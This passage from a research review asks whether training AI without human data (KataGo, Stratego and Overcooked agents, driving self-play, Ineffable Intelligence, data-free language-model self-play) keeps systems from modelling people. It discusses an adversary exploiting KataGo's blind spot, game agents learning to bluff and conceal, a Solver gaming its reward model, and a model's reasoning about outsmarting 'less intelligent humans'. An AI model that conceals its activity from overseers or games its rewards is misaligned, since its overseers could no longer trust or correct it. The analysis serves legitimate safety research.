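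Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause of the weakness. If an engine rates rings as safe, neither it nor the copy it plays against will try to capture one. Rings are also rare in ordinary games, so even over millions of games the engine seldom has a loss that would correct its estimate. In the transformer's training run, the weakness appeared early and showed no sign of shrinking as the engine got stronger.

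But the repairs suggest that self-play is only part of the cause. During the nine rounds, KataGo faced an opponent that attacked rings, and it learned to beat that opponent without learning to judge rings in general. A beginner who can count liberties can count them for a group of any shape, but KataGo seems to have learned something that works for the shapes it has trained on. More varied opponents would therefore help only if they covered enough shapes or led the network to a more general rule.

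Engines trained on human games could help separate the two causes, but the evidence is limited. Tseng and colleagues cite another team's network, part convolutional and part transformer, that learned by imitating existing games instead of by self-play. It was less vulnerable to ring positions but still misjudged some. However, the games used in this line of work came from convolutional engines as well as people, so the network may have copied the engines' mistake.

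A network that KataGo's developers released in July 2024 allows a cleaner test. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, it learned to predict human moves from a large number of human games. Researchers could show this network and an ordinary self-play KataGo network the same pairs of positions, with the ring complete in one and broken in the other, and compare their moves without search. If only the self-play network failed, the lack of human data would be the likely cause. If both failed, the problem would lie more in how neural networks learn. That would not be surprising, since rings are rare in human games too, and people can judge them correctly without seeing many.

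### What the fault means for human-free training

KataGo has a concept of a safe group and judges most groups better than any person, but the concept fails on groups that form a ring, which people handle without difficulty. A probe for this concept, trained and tested on positions from human games, could score highly on KataGo and still miss the failure, because those games contain so few rings. Evidence that a self-play engine shares a human concept therefore applies only to the kinds of position that researchers have tested.

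An engine that judged the ring correctly would save it without knowing anything about its opponent, so the fault is not the lack of a model of human players. Adding data on how people usually play might not help, because hardly anyone aimed for such positions before the adversary did.

The KataGo case is partly reassuring for Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal. A transit planner trained without human data might make an error that any passenger would notice, but it would be less able to hide the error from its reviewers. The reviewers would still have to check the situations where it errs. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo to study games since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its misjudgment of rings until they trained a program to beat it.

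## Stratego and Overcooked, where other players' habits matter

An engine trained without human data can beat people at chess and Go, because equilibrium play in games with full information works against any opponent. Results in these games therefore reveal little about human-free training for tasks where success depends on what others tend to do. Stratego and the cooking game Overcooked are harder tests. In Stratego, players cannot see the ranks of their opponent's pieces and have to guess them from how the pieces move. In Overcooked, two players share a goal, so a wrong guess about the other player hurts both.

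### Inferring a hidden piece

In Stratego, each of two players secretly arranges 40 pieces on their side of the board. A piece attacks by moving onto an enemy piece's square. Both players then see what the two pieces are, and the weaker one leaves the board. The strongest piece is the 10. The Scout, a 2, is one of the weakest, and the Spy is weaker still but captures the 10 if it attacks first. A player wins by capturing the opponent's Flag. Each player can arrange their pieces in more than 10³³ ways, whereas a Texas hold'em player can hold only 1,326 different hands.

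Suppose that Red has an 8 and an unidentified blue piece moves towards it. Red knows from earlier captures that the piece is either Blue's 10 (probability 1/4) or a Scout (probability 3/4). Red can retreat or attack. Suppose also that Blue gains 1 point if Red retreats, gains 3 if Red attacks the 10 and loses the 8, and loses 1 if Red attacks a Scout. If Blue doesn't advance, neither side gains anything.

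Blue should always advance with the 10. Let *b* be the probability that Blue also advances with a Scout, which is a bluff. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an advancing piece is the 10 is

$$P(10 \mid \text{advance}) = \frac{\tfrac14 \times 1}{\tfrac14 \times 1 + \tfrac34 \times b} = \frac{1}{1+3b}$$

| How often Blue bluffs with a Scout | Chance that the advancing piece is the 10 | Red's best reply | Blue's average gain |
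|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | Retreat | 0.25 |
| One time in three | 50% | Either | 0.50 |
| Always | 25% | Attack | 0 |

Red sees the same board in all three cases. Red's estimate depends on what it assumes about Blue's strategy, so Red needs an opponent model.

Bluffing one time in three guarantees Blue an average of 0.5 points whatever Red does, and no other strategy guarantees more. This is equilibrium play, which Blue can work out from the rules alone. In games with hidden information, it usually has to include some random choices. A model of how people play could still help Blue score more. If Red is a cautious person who retreats 80% of the time, bluffing with every Scout earns 0.8 points on average, though an opponent who always attacked would cut that to 0.

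### How DeepNash learned to bluff

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned Stratego by self-play without human games. It doesn't search. Its network receives the position, the types each hidden piece could still be and the last 40 moves, and outputs a probability for each move. No part of the program explicitly estimates the opponent's pieces, so any such estimate must be implicit in the network's weights.

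Self-play can discover bluffing by trial and error. If the network never bluffs, its copy learns to retreat from every advance, which makes bluffing profitable. If it then bluffs too often, the copy learns to attack, which makes bluffing costly. The difficulty is that the two sides can go round in this circle forever. DeepNash damps the cycle by changing the reward *r* that each player *i* receives during training:

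$$\tilde r_i = r_i - \eta\,(d_i - d_j), \qquad d_i = \log \pi_i(a_i) - \log \rho_i(a_i)$$

Here π is a player's current strategy, ρ is a fixed reference strategy, *a* is the chosen move, and *d*ⱼ is the same quantity as *d*ᵢ for the opponent, *j*. A player's reward falls when the player chooses a move more often than the reference strategy does, and rises when the opponent does so. η sets the size of both changes. With these rewards, the players' strategies settle instead of circling. DeepNash then makes the settled strategy the new reference and repeats the process. This sequence provably converges to equilibrium play in small games, but DeepNash can only approximate it in Stratego.

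In one game against a person, DeepNash chased an 8 with an unidentified Scout, as a player might with the 10. The opponent lured the Scout next to their Spy and attacked, losing the Spy. In another game, DeepNash moved its real 10 in a way that looked like a bluff, and the opponent lost an 8 by attacking it. DeepNash also learned to value keeping its pieces' identities hidden. In one position it was behind by a 7 and an 8, but none of its remaining pieces had been identified, while the opponent had revealed their 10, their 9 and several others. The network estimated DeepNash's chance of winning at about 70%, and DeepNash won. Perolat and colleagues note that a human observer would naturally describe such play as "bluffing" and "deception".

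Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who worked with the team, influenced the program by testing successive versions and pointing out weaknesses for the developers to fix. This is another case of the selection by designers that Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal cannot remove.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website in April 2022 and reached third place in the site's rankings. This record overstates its strength, according to the team behind a later program, because most strong players had left Gravon by then. The remaining opponents also didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

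### Ataraxos and its guesses about hidden pieces

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a later program, Ataraxos, also trained entirely by self-play. It has one network for arranging the pieces and another for moving them. Like DeepNash's, its training discourages large changes of strategy. Ataraxos learned from 163 million games, about a thirtieth as many as DeepNash, and its training cost less than $8,000.

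Ataraxos adds an explicit estimate of the hidden pieces, made by a third network called the belief network. This network learned to predict the opponent's pieces from what a player can see. It trained on games that the finished program played against itself, where the identity of every hidden piece is available. Its estimate amounts to Red's calculation in the example, with Ataraxos's own strategy in place of the assumed value of *b*.

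Before each move, the program uses the belief network to generate possible arrangements of the hidden pieces. It tries each candidate move in these arrangements and plays on for up to 40 moves, with its move network playing both sides. It then shifts its move probabilities towards the candidates that did best, with a penalty for moving far from the move network's original choices.

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
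|---|---|
| No search | 2095 |
| Search, with hidden pieces inferred as if the opponent moved at random | 2148 |
| Search, with the belief network | 2218 |
| Search with the belief network, but no penalty for straying | 1733 |

Replacing the random opponent with a copy of Ataraxos gained about 70 points, although the two ratings' margins of error overlap slightly. The last row shows the danger of trusting an opponent model too much. Without the penalty, according to Sokota and colleagues, the search exploits quirks of the move network that other opponents don't share.

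In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to his play and earned extra money for every win or draw, so he had time and an incentive to look for a weakness. At that year's world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that a self-play program beat the two strongest human players of Generals.io, an online strategy game that also has hidden information, 189–67 and 32–18.

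These results show that a program can bluff against people without a model of how humans play. They are not enough to show that Ataraxos plays close to equilibrium, because 20 games against one person are a much weaker test than the trained adversary that exposed KataGo's mistake about rings.

The developers expected people to play differently from their program. While training the belief network, they randomly switched off parts of it so that it would cope better with unfamiliar positions, which they thought opponents "such as humans" might reach. This prepares the network for unfamiliar positions but gives it no information about how people play. Because the code and the records of Niemeijer's games are public, researchers could compare the network's accuracy in guessing his hidden pieces with its accuracy in self-play. The difference would show how much a model based on self-play misses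 about one very strong human.

Players who faced Ataraxos noticed that it plays differently from people. It makes some bluffs less often but tries others that people consider far too risky, and its moves reveal unusually little about its pieces. It also places its Flag in a back corner more often than people do, because they find that position hard to defend. These are only impressions, but they suggest that in Stratego, as in chess, self-play produced strategies that experts had rejected.

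The bluffing suggests a risk in Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal. They feared that a system with a good model of people could hide its activities from them. The Stratego programs learned to hide information from any opponent because their training rewarded it, so a virtual world with rivals and secrets could teach an AI to conceal things even if it never encountered a person there. Neither Stratego study tested whether such behaviour carries over outside the game.

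### Self-play agents with human partners

Carroll and colleagues used a small game tree to illustrate how a partner's mistake hurts both players, and they tested the point with people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks move around a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and carry it on a dish to a serving counter. Both receive 20 points for each soup. The study used five kitchens. Some were so cramped that the cooks easily blocked each other, and one forced them to pass ingredients across a counter.

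The team recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen. They split the recordings in half and trained one network on each half to imitate the players. They then trained a new agent with one imitator as its partner, and used the other imitator in place of a human when testing the agents. They compared the new agent with one trained by self-play and with agents that had trained together in a population of three.

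The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the human stand-in, often struggling to match even a program that simply imitated people. The agent that had trained with an imitator did much better. The same pattern appeared, less strongly, when 60 people each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The imitator-trained agent scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, but the researchers had excluded 41 games in which people didn't cooperate, many of them apparently testing the agent by getting in its way. With those games included, its lead over the self-play agent was not quite significant (*p* = 0.06).

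Carroll and colleagues describe how the self-play agents failed. In a kitchen with two pots, the agent used only one, and it stood waiting for its partner to collect soup from that pot while the person was filling the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it acted as if everyone would walk in the same direction and kept colliding with people until they gave way. Both habits work well with a copy that shares them. People adapted to some of these habits as they played, which may be why the difference was smaller with real people than with the stand-in.

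The self-play agents were also poor at predicting people's moves. But an agent trained with an imitator of human players might do better either because it learns how people behave or because a less predictable partner makes it more flexible. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely but could not rule it out.

### Varied partners instead of human data

Two years later, a DeepMind team (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) showed in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* that flexibility could account for much of the benefit. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that the agents developed different habits. They saved a copy of each agent before training, halfway to its final score and at the end. They then trained a new agent with all 96 copies as partners, a method they call Fictitious Co-Play. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had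 to adapt to them.

The researchers tested it with three kinds of partner it had not trained with. The table gives the average number of soups each pair delivered per game.

| Partner | Fictitious Co-Play | The same method with only fully trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Other self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Most of the improvement came from practice with weak partners. A half-trained program evidently makes enough mistakes, or leaves enough work undone, to prepare an agent to work with an inexperienced person. The Leela odds bots similarly benefited when their search treated the opponent as a weaker copy of Leela.

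In another study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with different agents. They delivered significantly more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with any other, including one that had trained with a model imitating human players. They also preferred it as a partner, though only narrowly over the agent trained with human data (*p* = 0.047). The Fictitious Co-Play agent divided its work between two pots about as evenly as people did, whereas the other agents strongly favoured one pot. One participant said that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck until the participant moved.

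Human data may still help with cooperation. The competing agent practised with a single imitator, trained on only about 50 minutes of recorded human play, instead of 96 varied partners. A fairer comparison would give both agents the same number of partners and vary only whether those partners had learned from people.

The Fictitious Co-Play agent never trained on human behaviour, but human data had a small role in its design. Strouse and colleagues chose the number of training partners by testing how well the agents worked with the model that imitated people. Pairs of an agent and this model delivered 8.4 soups when the agent had trained with four partners and 10.6 when it had trained with 32. Larger groups helped little.

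Later methods have tried to make the partners differ more. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), people playing in the ring-shaped kitchen scored higher with an agent trained for deliberately different habits than with an expert human partner. But variety helps only if it covers what people want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and tries to make tomato soup in a kitchen where onion soup is the best strategy. The Fictitious Co-Play agent had never trained with a partner who had this preference. It ignored what the person was doing and added onions, which made the soup worthless.

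### Partner models that partly fit people

An agent that adapts to many partners may need to estimate what each is like. Leela's training gives it no reason to do this. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, examined when agents learn to make these estimates. They trained Overcooked agents with artificial partners that differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. Each agent could decide which of the two jobs its partner did.

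Probes could read a partner's speed at each job from the agent's memory, and they became more accurate as the game went on. They did much worse on an agent trained without control over its partner's job, worse even than on an agent trained with only one partner. In this experiment, the agent learned most about its partner when it could use the information to influence what the partner did. This is a concern for the safety proposal because an AI that assigns work to others would have the same reason to learn about them, and a human model is dangerous because it can give an AI influence over people.

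All the partners in that experiment were programs. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, by Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), provides the best evidence on whether such a model also works with people. They trained an agent with self-play partners from three stages of training, as Strouse and colleagues had, but in a huge variety of generated kitchens. The agent also had to predict the next state of the kitchen, which requires predicting to some extent what its partner will do. In two kitchens it had never seen, it scored higher with 73 people than five other agents did.

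The agent predicted people's movements better than chance, though it had never trained on human behaviour. It was more accurate when the pair scored well, which suggests that skilled people are easier for it to predict.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict from the agent's activations whether an artificial partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training. When they applied it to games with people, those it classed as late-stage reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, though the relationship was loose. The agent also acted differently depending on how skilled its artificial partner was. In one position, it gave a well-trained partner the chance to finish filling a second pot, but with a beginner it made sure at least one soup started cooking.

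This is more than a chess engine's opponent model, because it distinguishes between partners and its estimates of skill partly fit people. It is still not a human model in the strict sense, because the agent learned what weak players are like from half-trained programs and has no information about mistakes typical of people. The researchers describe its estimate as one of broad skill rather than of a particular partner's intentions. Even so, an AI trained without human data can learn something that helps it tell an experienced person from a beginner, if its training partners differ in similar ways.

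### Half an hour of human driving

Road users have different destinations but need shared conventions, and a simulation's rules may not determine which ones. A program trained to reach its destination without crashing could learn to drive on the wrong side of the road, or in reverse. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how much human driving data it takes to correct this.

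They first trained a small network, the anchor, to imitate recordings of human drivers. They then trained a new driving program by self-play, with a reward of +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{self-play}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o),\, \pi(\cdot \mid o)\big)\big]$$

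The first term is the usual self-play loss. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that grows as the program's action probabilities π move away from the anchor's, τ, in the situations *o* that the program encounters. The program trained on roughly 60 years of simulated experience, and the anchor learned from as little as ten minutes of human driving.

For the main test, the program drove one car while the other road users followed recordings of real traffic.

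| Human driving used | Collisions the program caused | All collisions | Left the road | Reached the destination safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

The self-play program caused two thirds fewer collisions when it was given 30 minutes of human driving data, and more data made little further difference. A program that learned mainly by imitation caused collisions in 12.5% of the tests with the same 30 minutes of data, and in 1.6% with 52 days of it. But the 30 minutes barely changed how often the self-play program completed its journey safely, because it left the road more often.

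The anchor most clearly changed how the programs drove. Those with an anchor kept a greater distance from other cars, gave way at intersections and stopped rushing. They took 64 time steps on average to finish a drive, compared with 38 for pure self-play. A standard score for resemblance to human driving rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and did not improve with more. In the version that Cornelisse and colleagues analysed, the share of program-caused collisions severe enough to substantially raise the risk of serious injury also fell, from 23.3% to 2.0%.

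A small amount of data can have a large effect because self-play has already taught the program to steer, avoid obstacles and reach its destination. The program needs the recordings mainly to learn which of many workable ways of driving people use.

The test was limited because nobody drove alongside the program, and the recorded road users could not react to it, which made some collisions unavoidable. In the 200 hardest scenarios, programs with an anchor still caused collisions 2.1–2.8% of the time. Even the version without an anchor was not strictly human-free, because the cars' starting positions and destinations came from recordings of real drivers. KataGo's later training had the same problem, because some of its games began from human positions.

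The driving result is a reason to exclude even small amounts of human data if the goal is an AI that knows nothing about people. The anchor is a model of human driving, and half an hour of recordings was enough to build one that changed how the program behaved. Developers will often have a good reason to add such data, since other drivers are safer around a car that follows their conventions.

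## Attempts to extend human-free training beyond games

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, now runs a company that aims to build a general AI without human data. Chess and Go are the best precedents for this plan, but they have exact rules, a perfect simulator and a score that requires no human judgement. Most other problems lack at least one of these.

### What a game supplies

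The rules of chess determine which moves are legal and how each one changes the board. Even MuZero's practice games followed the exact rules.

Because a computer can follow a game's rules perfectly, the engine practises on the real game instead of an approximation. It can also practise fast. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, whereas running 44 million day-long laboratory experiments one after another would take about 120,000 years. A simulated laboratory would be quicker, but its errors add up. If a simulator gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets the whole of a 100-step plan right only 37% of the time. A learner that tries millions of plans will also tend to favour any that the simulator wrongly rates as good.

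Unlike a chess game, whose result is a matter of fact, a transit plan can be scored only after someone decides how to weigh journey times against cost, noise and the houses in its path.

| Task | Exact rules | Perfect simulator | Score without human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing chess or Go | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proving a given theorem in a formal language | Yes | Yes | Yes, a program checks every step |
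| Writing software that passes given tests | Yes | Mostly | Yes, but only as good as the tests |
| Designing a new material | Known physics | No, only approximations | Often, by measurement |
| Planning a city's transit | No | No | No |

The results from games are therefore a good guide to how well human-free training would work in formal mathematics, but not in transit planning. Even in mathematics, people usually choose which theorems are worth proving.

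### The "era of experience"

Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to maximise a reward), made the general case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that AI has nearly exhausted what human data can teach it in fields such as mathematics, coding and science, and that this data cannot contain discoveries nobody has made. An agent that acts and observes the consequences produces its own data, which improves as the agent does.

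They think human judgement also imposes a limit when it supplies the reward. If reviewers score a plan before anyone has tried it, the agent cannot learn that the plan is better than they think. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from measurable effects in the world. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked. Somebody still has to choose and weigh the measurements, so they suggest that a neural network could do this and that the user's feedback could adjust it. In symbols, the arrangement is roughly

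$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[u(\pi_\phi)\big], \qquad \pi_\phi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_\phi(x_t)\Big]$$

where *x*ₜ stands for the measurements at time *t*, *r* for the reward that the network with weights φ computes from them, π for the agent's strategy and *u* for the user's satisfaction. The agent learns to maximise the reward, and the user's reactions gradually change what the reward is. If it starts by counting only steps, the agent may wake the user at five in the morning for a walk. The user complains, and the network begins to count sleep as well.

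This is not human-free training, because *u* is a record of human behaviour. Silver and Sutton expect a little feedback to direct a great deal of autonomous learning, but even half an hour of human driving changed how the self-play driving program behaved. Their leading example of learning from experience, DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof, also used human data. They say it started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more.

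Silver and Sutton accept that autonomous agents give people fewer chances to intervene, and that systems further from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. But they also expect some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that its behaviour is worrying people and change it. People could also gradually correct a faulty reward, so that an AI told to make paperclips would not use up the Earth's resources. Trials in the physical world take time, which might slow an AI's improvement.

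The first of these benefits conflicts with Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal. An agent can respond to human concern only if it can recognise that concern, which requires some model of people. An agent with such a model can reduce the concern either by changing its behaviour or by hiding that behaviour. Which of these it learns depends on whether the reward differs between them.

Sutton also doubts that simulators are good enough. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a Sequoia Capital podcast episode, he and his former student Khurram Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it has learned. The two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such agents. If they are right, a general system cannot learn everything it needs in a simulated world and will have to keep learning in the real one, where much of what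 happens to it will depend on people. It could therefore learn a lot about humans even if it had never read human text.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is the largest attempt so far to put the argument into practice. He left DeepMind in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). By April the company had raised $1.1 billion, which the British Business Bank describes as the largest seed round (a start-up's first main funding) in European history. The bank invested $20 million, and the other investors include Nvidia, Google and the British government's Sovereign AI Fund. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that the deal valued the company at $5 billion.

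Ineffable plans to build a "superlearner", which it describes as a system that "discovers all knowledge from its own experience", from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs. Google Cloud (2026) published this description when it became the company's computing supplier. Ineffable expects the system to rediscover and then surpass language, science, mathematics and technology. According to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two partners at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, the system will have no pre-training, will imitate nobody and will learn "in a world built to teach it".

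That is close to the procedurally generated world that Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind, so Ineffable could become the first large test of their idea. But the reasons the company gives in its announcements are about capability. Silver wants AI that "transcends human limitations". The UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* contrasts systems that test ideas for themselves with systems that copy what people already know.

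Huang and Lin argue that human data holds a system back. They cite the rise in Elo rating from about 3,700 for AlphaGo to over 5,000 for AlphaGo Zero, which they credit to dropping human games and relying on self-play. But DeepMind also redesigned the network, which could account for most of that gain. Some of the team's earlier work beyond board games also used human data. Three of the six senior researchers and executives who joined as "cofounders" in 2026 had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, and AlphaStar began by imitating human games.

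The announcements describe a goal and a supply of computing power, but they report no experiments and don't specify what the superlearner's world will contain or what will count as success in it. In June, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company had "grand ambitions and no product". In September the company confirmed its new hires to Kahn but declined to comment further. Neither Google Cloud's announcement nor the government's discusses safety, but both are mainly about investment and hardware, so the omission is little evidence of what the company intends.

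The reward is the hardest part of the plan to infer from games. Kahn notes that the person training a reinforcement learning system decides what the reward is. A single general reward, such as one for predicting what will happen next, would contain almost no information about people, but it would also give the superlearner no reason to do anything they want. Separate rewards for useful tasks would solve that problem by giving the system information, task by task, about what people value.

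Agents trained without human data might well invent a language if they needed to cooperate, but it would not be English, because English words are arbitrary human conventions. A superlearner could produce a proof or a computer program without English, but it would need human text or human teachers to take instructions in ordinary words or explain why it chose one design over another. Developers could still get some safety benefit by adding these only at the end of training. They would have a checkpoint from before the system was exposed to any human data, and could probe it for models of people at a stage when it had little reason to have any.

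### Language models that train "without data"

Some researchers describe their methods for training language models as data-free, although these methods start with models already trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Like AlphaZero, the models then generate their own practice material.

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues had one model both invent and solve programming puzzles. Each puzzle involves a short program, an input and an output. The model either sees two of these and works out the third, or writes the program from several examples of inputs and outputs. A computer runs the code to check that the puzzle is valid and the answer correct. The model receives a reward for each correct solution. For inventing a puzzle, it receives nothing if all its attempts at a solution fail, and otherwise a reward equal to the share of attempts that failed. A puzzle it solves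 one time in four gives a reward of 0.75 and one it always solves gives none, so the scheme favours puzzles that are hard but possible.

As in chess, the scoring requires no human judgement. But the main experiments started from versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a language model already trained on human text and code. "Zero data" means the researchers added no human-written puzzles or solutions after that.

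Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, applied a similar idea to ordinary requests, such as questions about schools. One model plays two roles. As the Challenger it writes requests, and as the Solver it writes several answers to each. A second model, the reward model, scores every answer. If *R*(*q*, *a*) is the score of answer *a* to request *q*, *V*(*q*) the average score of the *G* answers to that request, and *V̄* the average over all requests, then the training signals are

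$$V(q) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R(q, a_j), \qquad A_{\text{Solver}} = R(q,a) - V(q), \qquad A_{\text{Challenger}} = \bar{V} - V(q)$$

Training makes outputs with a positive signal more likely and those with a negative signal less likely. Suppose the answers to one request score 0.7 and 0.9, and those to another score 0.1 and 0.3. The averages are 0.8 and 0.2, and the overall average is 0.5. The Challenger's signal is −0.3 for the first request and +0.3 for the second, so it learns to write more requests like the second. The Solver's signal is +0.1 for the better answer to each request and −0.1 for the worse one.

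Human data enters this loop in several places. The starting model, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, was trained on human text and then to follow instructions. The reward model was trained on data about which answers people prefer. Throughout training, a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, partly to stop the Challenger from drifting into meaningless text. The anchor in the driving experiment works the same way.

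Even so, the game sometimes degenerated. With one reward model, the Solver learned to score well by answering most requests in Python, whether or not that helped. Kuba and colleagues fixed this by having a copy of the starting model grade each exchange on seven points and adding the grade to both roles' rewards. One point depends on whether "this user will most likely like the form and the style" of the answer. So a method described as data-free trains the model towards answers that the model predicts a person would approve of, which was Kumar and Garrabrant's first worry.

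The method worked about as well as conventional training when tested on a standard set of requests. GPT-4o, another language model, compared each trained model's responses with those of the original model. An untrained copy would win a third of these comparisons and tie another third. The self-play model won 40.6% and the conventionally trained one 40.9%. Adding self-play after conventional training raised the figure to 43.1% but made the model worse on a set of requests typical of chatbot users. Kuba and colleagues suspect that the Challenger's requests had become too orderly.

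Neither method could easily start from random weights, as AlphaZero did. A chess program that chooses legal moves at random still finishes its games, and some end in checkmate, so it has results to learn from at the start. Random text almost never forms a working program, and a reward model's score for gibberish provides little useful information. Pre-training on human text solves this problem for the language models.

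Pretraining also gives these models plenty of information about people. Zhao and colleagues reported a worrying piece of reasoning from a run that started from a Llama model, in which the model described its aim as outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One such sentence is poor evidence that the model had that goal, but a system that had seen only its own code puzzles would have had no information about humans.

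### Can a useful system avoid learning what people want?

Kumar and Garrabrant raised this difficulty themselves. Most methods for making AI useful infer what people want from their choices or approval. Without that information, engineers have to write down the whole objective, and written objectives tend to leave out things people care about. It is also unclear how to use a powerful system that has no information about human values. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even if such a system could prove any theorem or build objects atom by atom, giving people access to it would not by itself produce the future they want.

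They also worried that developers who avoid human models could fall behind competitors who use them. A system that models people can work out what a vague request means, and for some jobs the best method may be to copy how people think.

A commenter on their article put the objection more strongly, in terms of information. Selecting the behaviour people want from everything an AI could do takes a certain number of bits, each of which halves the possibilities. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no features of a transit plan matter to people, and they want only one combination. If engineers specify 12 of the features, 2⁸ or 256 combinations still fit, and the planner has no basis for picking the right one. Supplying the other eight bits means telling the system more about people. The commenter concluded that the most useful systems will be ones that understand people very well, and that avoiding human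 models limits how useful a system can be.

On this view, methods such as limiting an AI's side effects seem to need no human model only because they aim to prevent harm. Doing something useful takes many more bits of information. The commenter thought the proposal could matter only if developers could give up performance, either because they had all agreed to or because one of them was far ahead. In the second case, the leader's AI would have to help prevent others from building dangerous systems, without being able to predict how society would react to its actions.

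Another participant replied that the aim is to avoid particular hazards, which may not require removing every trace of humanity from a system. The first very capable AIs might need only enough ability for a limited purpose. One that works solely on biochemistry or electrical engineering might never have to reason about who built it or what mistakes that person tends to make. The participant conceded that nobody yet knew how to define such a restriction precisely.

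Chess and Go support this reply for tasks that people can specify completely. The rules of chess contain all the information the engine needs about its goal, and any winning move will do. The same is true of a theorem stated in a formal language. For many other tasks, people could divide the work with a human-free system. The system might search for molecules that bind to a given protein, using measurements to score them, while doctors decide which side effects are acceptable. This keeps information about patients' preferences out of the system, but it is slower than letting the system choose, and it works only if the doctors can evaluate what the system proposes.

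The objection about competition is harder to answer, because developers can always add human data later. The volunteers behind Leela added it when they wanted to beat people in odds games, and the driving researchers added it to reduce collisions. Silver's approach, which Huang and Lin call "genuinely contrarian", will test part of the objection. If the superlearner matches systems trained on human text at science or mathematics, developers in those fields will have less reason to use human data. They will still need a way to tell the superlearner which problems to work on.
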